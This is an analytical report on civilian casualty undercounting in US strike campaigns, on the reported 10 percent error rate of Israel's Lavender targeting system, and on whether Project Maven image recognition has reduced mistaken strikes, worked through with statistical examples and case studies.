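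Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) gives reasons to think its count of civilian deaths was too low. The reporters left out west Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and the families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps. The coalition also had better informants in Nineveh than in some other provinces. The comparison within the three areas depends least on these factors. At least 21 civilians died there in strikes that matched the coalition's own logs to within 50 meters, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths.

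Coalition officials usually explained civilian deaths by saying that fighters hid among the population. That explanation fit about a third of the strikes that killed civilians. In about half, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby, though a target may have left before the strike or before the reporters visited. In one case, a local informant reported a mortar under some trees. The coalition struck after the mortar had gone, killing five members of a family.

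Khan later checked cases that the military had accepted as credible. At 35 sites in Iraq and Syria, reporters found the exact point of impact and survivors. About 37% of the credible allegations had begun with a ground investigation by journalists or private groups, and in those cases the official tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the others, the reporters found nearly twice as many dead as the military had admitted. They could check only places where witnesses remained, so this ratio may not hold everywhere.

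The largest gap was at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that American special operations forces bombed in July 2016. They reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas". A full military investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might also have died. Khan's team collected names house by house and counted more than 120 dead villagers, who had gone to the edge of the hamlet to shelter from the fighting. The military's total for civilian deaths in the whole air war in Iraq and Syria was then 1,417, and correcting the Tokhar count would add about 100.

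### Official and outside totals

In July 2016 the Obama administration's Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 counterterrorism strikes outside recognized war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same strikes, according to Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

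| Campaign | Official civilian deaths | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 380–801 (Bureau) |
| The same, 2016 | 1 | 4–6 (Bureau) |
| Coalition airstrikes in Iraq, 2014 to autumn 2017 | 466 | up to 3,000 (Airwars) |
| Somalia, 2007 to February 2020 | 2 | 71–139 (Airwars) |

The 2016 row comes from figures that Airwars keeps in its archive, and the Iraq row from Khan and Gopal.

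The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) pointed out that the administration gave no account of individual cases. Nobody could therefore compare its count with the Bureau's death by death. The Bureau had by then named 213 civilians killed under Obama in Pakistan alone, nearly twice the government's highest figure for all countries. A name gives investigators something to check, though it doesn't prove that the person was a civilian.

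The government's minimum total for all the dead is 2,436, and the Bureau's is 2,753. The difference of 317 is almost the same as the difference between their minimum civilian counts, which is 316, so the totals don't establish that the two counted the same deaths and disagreed only about who the dead were. The government may have missed about 300 civilian deaths, recorded about 300 civilians as fighters, or done some of both.

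ODNI also stated that its non-combatant range included people whom agencies had too little evidence to call combatants. The Times had reported the opposite rule for military-age males. ODNI's statement is hard to reconcile with the CIA's records, which identified about 150 people killed in 14 months only as "other militants". If the agency had counted them all as non-combatants, they alone would have exceeded the range's upper limit of 116. Analysts may have later found evidence that many of them were combatants, or accepted the original signature as enough evidence.

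Chris Woods, who founded the Bureau's drone project and then Airwars, argued in an Airwars piece that the government's total seemed to leave out two well-known strikes. At least 35 civilians died at the Datta Khel jirga and 41 in the 2009 strike in Yemen. The sum, 76, falls between the government's lower and upper figures, so its range could include both strikes. If it does, the government counted at most 40 civilian deaths in the other 471 strikes.

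U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged two civilian deaths in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Airwars reviewed 61 alleged incidents and kept the 31 that AFRICOM had confirmed or that Airwars graded "fair", a grade that requires at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. Those incidents killed 71 to 139 civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. By November 2023, the number of deaths AFRICOM acknowledged had risen to five.

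Officials knew about some deaths that were missing from the public count. An AFRICOM file obtained by The Intercept lists 14 allegations from 2018, including two that the command had judged credible but never disclosed. Both involved ground operations with local forces, and civilians had died in one. In Syria in 2019, American jets bombed a crowd near the Euphrates. The military first assessed that about 70 people had died, most of them women and children, but it did not acknowledge the strike (Ramming Chappell, 2024). The Pentagon later reviewed the case and classified the whole investigation. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* notes that outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone spoke to the survivors.

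### The strike near El Buur, April 1, 2018

The first two civilian deaths AFRICOM acknowledged were Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. They had accepted a lift in a pickup truck in central Somalia. A special operations task force was watching the truck and logging each "ADM", or adult male, who got in or out. Its members disagreed about whether the truck held four people or five. A missile hit the truck, and Luul ran away carrying Mariam. The task force took them for a single survivor, and a second missile killed them seconds after the first.

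The next day AFRICOM announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. Somali news outlets contradicted this immediately, and by May the task force had appointed one of its own officers to investigate. The Intercept (2023) obtained the officer's report, the first such document on an American drone strike in Africa to become public.

While reviewing the drone footage, the officer found that one of the "adult males" had been a woman with a child. The report attributed the error mainly to time pressure and noted that some members of the team had no experience analyzing live video. It concluded that the strike had followed the rules and that the procedures had not caused the error.

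Investigators could correct one mistake by reviewing the same footage and still miss others. After repeated viewings, the most experienced analyst counted six people in the truck, but three Somali government sources said there had been seven. Several of the men belonged to the armed group al-Shabab, but a Somali official and others said that one of the dead, 20-year-old Yusuf Dahir Ali, was a student on his way home for the school break. If they were right, the corrected total of two civilian deaths was still one too low. The officer doubted that anyone would ever learn who the woman and child were, but a reporter later met eight of their relatives in Mogadishu.

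AFRICOM did not admit the two deaths until April 2019 and blamed a "reporting error" for the delay. It said the task force had not told its headquarters about the investigation until months after it ended. That may be why researchers who reviewed AFRICOM's handling of 37 allegations from Somalia and Libya found no formal investigation of this type. They also found that AFRICOM had not interviewed any civilian witnesses.

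### The military's objections

ODNI argued that government analysts can use intercepted calls, informants and video that outsiders never see. Analysts may know that a man whose neighbors call him a farmer was giving orders in an armed group, and in any one case an outsider can't rule that out. But the same intelligence often led to the strike. If a bad tip marked a house as a headquarters, an investigator who checks the file afterwards will find the same bad tip. Secret intelligence about membership also matters less when the dead are women and children, who made up 24 of the 43 civilians killed in Qaiyara.

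Commanders also object that outside counts depend on what local people claim. Lt. Gen. Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against Islamic State and later led AFRICOM, wrote in 2017 that critics often relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". ODNI warned that armed groups deliberately spread false reports. Both objections have some merit when tallies are compiled from a distance, because two news outlets may be repeating one villager's story, and people living under al-Shabab may be afraid to say that a dead man was a fighter.

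The objection is much weaker against reporters who went to the sites. A hostile source can also still be accurate. The first video of the dead in Zerai came from Islamic State's media agency. The coalition eventually accepted those deaths and at least two other allegations it had rejected, after reporters or human rights researchers visited the sites. Outsiders pursued these cases because the evidence was strong, so we can't infer from them how many of the other rejected allegations were true.

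Officials add that investigators often can't enter hostile territory. That was true of Mosul in 2016 and is still true of much of rural Somalia, but it doesn't explain why the coalition left the site visits to two journalists after Iraqi forces had retaken Qaiyara. Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air war from Qatar, told the journalists that finding the truth would take "a combination of both" kinds of evidence.

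The official count of civilian deaths tends to be too low, because a death is not added if evidence is missing at any step. Outside counts can be too high, when a source passes off a fighter as a civilian or blames the United States for another country's bomb, or too low, when nobody reports a strike. Woods thought Airwars might be missing many deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was thin. In Qaiyara, an airstrike killed eight-year-old Riam and five-year-old Daoud as they hid under the stairs, and no public database listed them until Khan and Gopal came to the house. The true number of civilian deaths may therefore be higher than both counts.

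## What does the reported 10 percent error rate of Israel's Lavender system mean?

Israeli intelligence officers put the error rate of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, at about 10%. The United States has not published a similar estimate for its signatures. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so at that rate about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. The figure covers only errors in who was listed, and leaves out most of the ways in which a strike on a listed person could kill civilians.

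### How Lavender reportedly worked

Before the war, the army kept a list of a few dozen "human targets", senior commanders it was willing to bomb at home with their families present. Officers built the case against each one by hand. After Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, the army extended the category to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used software to find them.

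Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same six intelligence officers as sources, so it doesn't independently confirm their accounts.

According to the officers, Lavender compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with known militants and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The officers did not list the features it used. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, suggests features for a machine of this kind, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often.

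The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss the method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), where Rehak calls it positive-unlabeled learning. As with SKYNET, the computer learns to distinguish a few confirmed examples, here militants, from a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The resulting score measures how closely a person resembles the confirmed militants. A score of 80 cannot be read as an 80% chance of being a militant unless someone has checked how many people with that score are militants.

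Officers could move the threshold. The senior officer among the six, identified as B., said they lowered it for attacks on days when they ran out of targets. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and the number "changed all the time" because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, which was easy to tell from the voice. The military wings had no women, so a female target had to be a mistake. This check could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter. Some lower-ranking officers thought the protocol so outrageous that they checked further, Abraham said in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024).

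All six officers joined the war effort after October 7 and had worked with such systems. Most were critical of what the army had asked them to do, but B. also defended Lavender, saying it had "proven itself" and was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify. Abraham and Szor (2026) have since presented more testimony in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's review.

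### Wrong flags among all flags

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of the flags correct, according to the +972 article, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. The 10% error rate is therefore the share of flags judged wrong, which makes the positive predictive value 90%.

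The reported 10% error rate is the share of people marked by Lavender who were wrongly marked, which gives a positive predictive value of 90%. That value already reflects how rare militants are, so it needs no adjustment for the base rate. The 10% can't be a false-alarm rate, because wrongly flagging 10% of Gaza's civilians would have marked more than 220,000 people, about six times the longest reported list. On the officers' figures, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 of some 2.25 million civilians, a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. The sample doesn't provide a miss rate, because the staff reportedly checked only people whom Lavender had marked.

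Chance variation in the sample is a fairly small problem, since 30 errors in 300 flags would suggest a true rate of roughly 7% to 14%. How the staff decided which flags were wrong matters more. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, which had built the system, reached the 90% figure by cross-checking Lavender's predictions, but it is unclear what the unit checked them against. Since the army had not routinely followed junior militants, it probably had little information on many of them. If the staff looked at the same phone records that had produced the scores, they would have tended to repeat Lavender's mistakes.

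The error rate depends just as much on the definition of a militant. The +972 article describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later describes the other 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so police officers and rescue workers could be affiliated with it without being fighters. Suppose 100 flagged people include 75 fighters, 15 civil employees of the Hamas government and 10 people with no connection to the group. The error rate is 10% if any affiliation with Hamas counts as correct, but 25% if only fighters count.

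One officer found the boundary vague even for individuals. He asked whether a person who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left the group, counted as an operative. Two careful checkers could answer differently and so report different error rates from the same files.

Even a sound estimate would apply only to the threshold the army was using when the staff drew the sample. Suppose they drew it from a list of 10,000 people, 10% of whom were not militants, and the army then lowered the threshold, adding 27,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of whom were not militants. The list would then contain 9,100 wrong names out of 37,000, or about 25%, but officers might still quote 10%. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". If the staff sampled at the loosest threshold, 10% would overstate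 the error rate at stricter ones. The published accounts don't specify which threshold they used.

An overall rate also hides differences between people on the list. If the score is at all informative, a man just above the threshold is more likely to be a civilian than a man with a score near 100. One officer said the protocol was to accept a doubtful result because "you know that statistically it's fine". But the legal presumption of civilian status applies to each person, including the man just above the threshold.

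An error rate measured in October could have been out of date by December, because the war may have made some features less useful. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 3% of civilians change address often, a likelihood ratio of 10. Once bombing and evacuation orders have displaced most of the population, nearly everyone changes address often and the ratio falls towards 1. Software that still used the peacetime ratio would count displacement as evidence of militancy. Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used this feature, and Unit 8200 reportedly adjusted the algorithm during the first weeks of the war.

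### Civil employees in the training data

An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants.

Including ministry employees in the training data could put other civilians at risk. Suppose that 20% of fighters, 90% of ministry employees and 10% of everyone else regularly call government offices. If all the training examples are fighters, the software learns that such calls are twice as common among militants as in the general population. If 30% of the examples are ministry employees, 41% of the examples make such calls, and the software learns that they are about four times as common among militants. It then gives too much weight to the calls of a building contractor or a hospital clerk. The officer similarly warned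 that training on people with a "civilian communication profile" made Lavender more likely to select civilians.

The sample might not have revealed the problem. If the staff checking it also counted ministry employees as Hamas operatives, they would have recorded those flags as correct. The same loose definition would then have served as a proxy label in both training and testing.

Lavender also reportedly sometimes mistakenly marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Abraham told The New Yorker that, according to intelligence sources, the army knew the list included thousands of civilians. He had been unable to establish how many were police officers, journalists or people with a militant's name.

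### The right name at the wrong address

Abraham explained in the same interview that, to bomb a militant at home, the army had to determine whether the person belonged to a military wing, where his house was, how he communicated, and when he was at home. The sample tested only the first of these answers. If each answer is right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones are right, all four are right in about 66% of cases.

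B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a marked man gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", who might then be bombed at home with his family. A check of the list could easily miss these errors, because the name in the file really was a militant's. Some may still be part of the 10%, if Lavender had scored the phone's new user instead of its previous one. The published accounts don't distinguish between these two kinds of case.

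A system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. The bombing sometimes followed hours later. In a case described in the +972 article, officers understood that a target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. An error rate based only on whether the army had the right name on its list would not count this strike as an error.

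### Deaths accepted in advance

Two of the officers said the army in the first weeks permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later dropped to five and then rose again. When the target was a senior commander, the army several times approved strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The 10% error rate does not include any of these deaths, because the army had accepted them before the strike.

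The table assumes 100 strikes that each kill the marked person. It also assumes that 90 of the marked people are fighters, in line with the reported error rate, and that all the bystanders are civilians.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Total killed | Fighters as a share of the dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 200 | 45% |
| 5 | 600 | 15% |
| 15 | 1,600 | 6% |

The last row uses one of the reported limits, so the average toll may have been much lower. But with five bystanders per strike, even a perfect list would raise the fighters' share of deaths only from 15% to 17%. The decision to bomb junior militants at home affects that share far more than the list's accuracy does.

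The limit also depended on an estimate of how many people were inside. Software reportedly reduced the number of residents before the war by the share of the neighborhood that had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. This estimate could be correct on average but wrong for every house on a street if some were empty and others were full of displaced relatives. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the army in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

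In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after such a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped these checks for junior militants marked with AI, to save time, so they often did not know whether the marked man had died. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, points out that without such feedback a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions change. The army also lost its best chance to find out whether the 10% estimate was accurate.

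### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and keeping information on militants up to date, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

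The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI center. He described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He said the army first used it in May 2021. He may have been describing a different system from the one the IDF calls a database. Either way, listing a person as a militant in a database classifies that person, so the database's error rate is still in question.

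The dispute over human review matters more. If analysts checked every name against separate evidence, they could have removed many of the wrong ones, and the error rate among people attacked would have been below 10%. The IDF's statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks, so both could be accurate if practice departed from the rules. But the officers also said that the army had approved the brief checks.

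The pace of the bombing makes it less plausible that every target was thoroughly reviewed. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, although the total covers all kinds of targets and the army had prepared some before the war. Ben Daniel argues that even a more precise system can lead to more deaths if it makes many more attacks possible. The arithmetic supports this, since a list of 50 commanders with a 20% error rate would contain ten wrong names, while a list of 37,000 names with a 10% error rate would contain 3,700.

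### The army's database of dead fighters

In August 2025 the same three news organizations reported on a different database, in which Israeli military intelligence recorded the deaths of named militants. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the database named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the two military wings. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted 53,000 deaths. If all 8,900 were included in that total, they made up 17% of the dead, and the other 83% were civilians.

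This calculation counts as civilians all the dead whom the army had not named as fighters, which is the opposite of the American default for military-age males. Intelligence sources said the database probably missed some dead fighters, including those whom nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. "At least 83%" is therefore too strong. If 5,000 more fighters had died unnamed, the civilian share would be 74%. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had claimed about one civilian death for each militant killed. For that to be true, about 17,600 more of the 53,000 dead would have to be fighters, twice as many as the army had named.

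The Health Ministry's count may also be too low, possibly by tens of thousands. If most of the uncounted dead were civilians, the true civilian share of deaths would be higher than calculated.

The army's chief of staff had given a much larger figure in January 2025, saying that 20,000 militants had been killed. Intelligence sources traced some of the high public counts to an older tally that listed no names and relied on field commanders' reports. One source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Being unarmed doesn't prove that someone was a civilian, but the labels resemble the American use of EKIA.

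The army confirmed that the database exists. When +972 and Local Call first asked about the figures, the army did not dispute them and described counting dead militants as a complex intelligence process. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same figures, the army called them incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It gave no alternative total and did not immediately explain why its replies differed.

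The 83% is not an estimate of Lavender's error rate, because it includes bystanders and people killed by ground troops or in strikes unrelated to the system. The database of 47,653 names might still allow a better test of Lavender than the original sample. Intelligence sources said the army had compiled the names from the armed groups' own internal documents. If so, they would be largely independent of the phone and travel patterns that Lavender reportedly used, and an auditor could check how many of the 37,000 marked people appeared in the database. The journalists could not verify the documents, which could be incomplete or out of date. They also obtained only the totals, so only someone with access to both lists could make this comparison.

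Later figures concern the war as a whole. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from the conflict monitor ACLED for the six months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. According to Ben Daniel, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total death toll of about 70,000 in January 2026, after the army had routinely disputed the Health Ministry's figures during the fighting. The army has not published a list of names that would let outsiders check how many of the dead were fighters.

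## Has AI image recognition reduced mistaken strikes?

No published evidence shows that AI image recognition has reduced mistaken strikes. Airwars compared American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced image-recognition software there in December 2017 and found that civilian deaths rose. The software may not have caused the rise, because the United States loosened its strike rules the same year and then attacked much more often. Such software could plausibly protect civilians, but mainly if armed forces use it to look for civilians as well as targets.

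### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Maven uses computer vision, a kind of AI that finds and labels objects in images, such as people, vehicles or buildings. In an early demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

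Google worked on the project at first but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that displays the software's detections alongside other intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a possible target appears on the screen in a yellow box. The user can select it, compare nearby available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack. In 2024, the version used by U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

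The main benefit of AI image recognition is speed. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. In 2026 the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

### Recognizing a truck and recognizing an enemy

Computer vision can identify an object as a truck. Whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, and an image rarely shows either.

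Suppose a district has 1,000 pickup trucks, 20 of them carrying fighters, and the software finds 60% of all trucks. Analysts then apply a signature, such as armed men driving toward a border, that flags half the fighters' trucks and 1% of the others. They flag about six trucks carrying fighters and six carrying civilians. If the software found every truck, they would flag about ten of each. About half the flags would still be correct, but more civilians would be in danger.

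Better image recognition helps more when the object itself is strong evidence of military or civilian status. Few civilians drive tanks, so software that reliably distinguishes a tank from a tractor prevents mistakes. Distinguishing a rifle from a shovel, or a child from an adult, would also help.

A high base rate of hostile targets can also make up for weak recognition. Officials have argued to Manson that in a war at sea, civilian boats would have time to leave a declared combat zone, so nearly everything still there would be hostile. That argument fails if some boats stay, and it does not apply to a city.

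A building's status can change even if its structure doesn't. The elementary school that a missile struck in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

Maven now includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former Maven official told Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Doing so is much closer to inferring status. If the patterns consist of journeys and meetings, they have the same weakness as the signatures that human analysts used in Pakistan and Yemen.

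### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends.

Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi relies on Manson's book for the software's role. Helicopters hit the men's vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

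If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was to treat it as a threat. A commander during a night raid had reason to worry about an approaching vehicle, but being near al-Baghdadi's compound was weak evidence that people driving through a village were a threat. If the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the men might have driven home unharmed.

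The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. An evaluation of Maven that relied on official findings would therefore record no civilian harm at Barisha.

### How accurate is the software?

Published accuracy figures vary widely, and most are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. But Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which also cites the book, reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain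 conditions, and sometimes below 10%.

In test results published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in bad conditions.

These figures may measure different things. Suppose a set of images contains 100 trucks. The software labels 60 of them correctly, but also labels 90 sheds and rocks as trucks. It has found 60% of the trucks, but 60% of its "truck" labels are wrong. Reports could therefore describe the same software as 60% accurate or as wrong more than half the time.

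The comparison with analysts also leaves out how much footage each can examine. If 1,000 trucks appear in a week's footage and analysts have time to watch a tenth of it, they will find about 84. Software that finds only 60% of the trucks but scans all the footage will find 600. This is a good reason to use the software for searching, but not to trust any one label, and someone still has to decide which of the 600 trucks matter.

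The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure for Maven's image recognition. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so the old results probably understate what the current software can do. But in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones covered in her book. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but fitting AI onto many different drones proved very difficult.

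### Why results fall in new conditions

To train a computer vision model, people label objects in thousands of images, and a computer adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. The model then depends on whatever visual features separated the labeled examples. If most of the trucks were dark shapes on pale sand, those features may include contrast with the ground. The same truck under trees or covered in snow has a different outline and much less contrast, so the model may miss it.

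Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the conditions that have hindered Maven. It adds that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq's, where weather can quickly change the landscape. An accuracy rate measured in one place can therefore be badly wrong in another, even with the same software.

New training images can fix some of this. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The American team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The models then began to find tanks. People can easily label a column of tanks correctly, but reliable examples of "a car carrying fighters" are much harder to collect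 because labelers may not know who was in the car.

Disguise is harder to fix because an opponent can keep changing it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them, presumably because its training images included few people moving or disguised in these ways. Fighters have a strong reason to learn such tricks and civilians do not, so disguise could increase civilians' share of the people the software detects.

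### How software could protect civilians

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) specifies how AI could do so. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organization that has analyzed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians.

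CNA found that in about half the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, the attackers had mistaken civilians for the target. American commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target. In most of the other cases CNA reviewed, across several wars, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. CNA (2024) later grouped the failures into four types: poor communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, biased or false assumptions, and not considering ways to reduce the harm. All four are failures of people and organizations, so a tool that caught them could save lives.

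Lewis and Ilachinski propose several such tools. One would monitor the area around a target and warn if anyone walked or drove into it, because drone operators often zoom in just before they fire and can easily miss newcomers. Another would compare the latest images with those used to estimate civilian harm and point out changes, such as extra cars outside a house. A third would warn operators if the vehicle they were following was no longer the one they had started with. Software could also look for the red cross or red crescent on a hospital, an approach Australia's armed forces have tried in field experiments.

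A warning of this kind can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose civilians are about to enter the target area in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. The software warns of 40 of these cases and gives false alarms in 95 (10%) of the other 950, so about 30% of its 135 warnings are right. That would be far too low for choosing people to kill, but a false alarm here delays the strike and sometimes lets the target escape. Crews would still need to keep looking for civilians, because the software misses 10 of the 50 cases.

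The August 2021 drone strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul killed ten people. One member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if the military had used AI to analyze its drone video sooner. The video had shown evidence of a child, so a warning from image recognition software might have stopped the strike.

But better object recognition would not have corrected the original mistake, because the analysts had correctly identified the car as a white Corolla but were wrong about its driver. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest checking whether a suspect stops at places associated with civilian life, since Ahmadi's car had reportedly visited the office of an aid organization. That requires a good map of such places and a willingness to count them as evidence, which are harder to achieve than image recognition.

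Lewis and Ilachinski had not seen any armed forces set out to acquire equipment because it would help protect civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and later hired about 166 people for the wider effort. According to Crootof, the Pentagon has since scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

### Somalia before and after Maven

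Engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have had an advantage there. The military introduced it in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces.

Shabibi's study, published in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per 100 strikes are this report's own calculations from the figures Bot Mutiny reports.

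| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, largely because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike for about 19.

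The increase in risk per strike is less certain than the increase in deaths. The last row of the table implies that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The comparison also depends on what people reported. Airwars' count could have risen partly because journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to the country as the strikes increased. Official figures would be a poor substitute, since U.S. Africa Command has acknowledged few civilian deaths there.

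### Looser rules and more strikes

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the "near certainty" standard for strikes there. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. Amnesty concluded in 2019 that the looser rules had allowed deadly misidentifications, although Africa Command rejected all its findings, according to The Intercept (2019). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

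Any of these changes could have raised the risk to civilians even without AI. They also make the comparison less reliable, because the two years before Maven include nine months under the new rules. A fairer test would compare those nine months with the period after December 2017, but it would include even fewer strikes.

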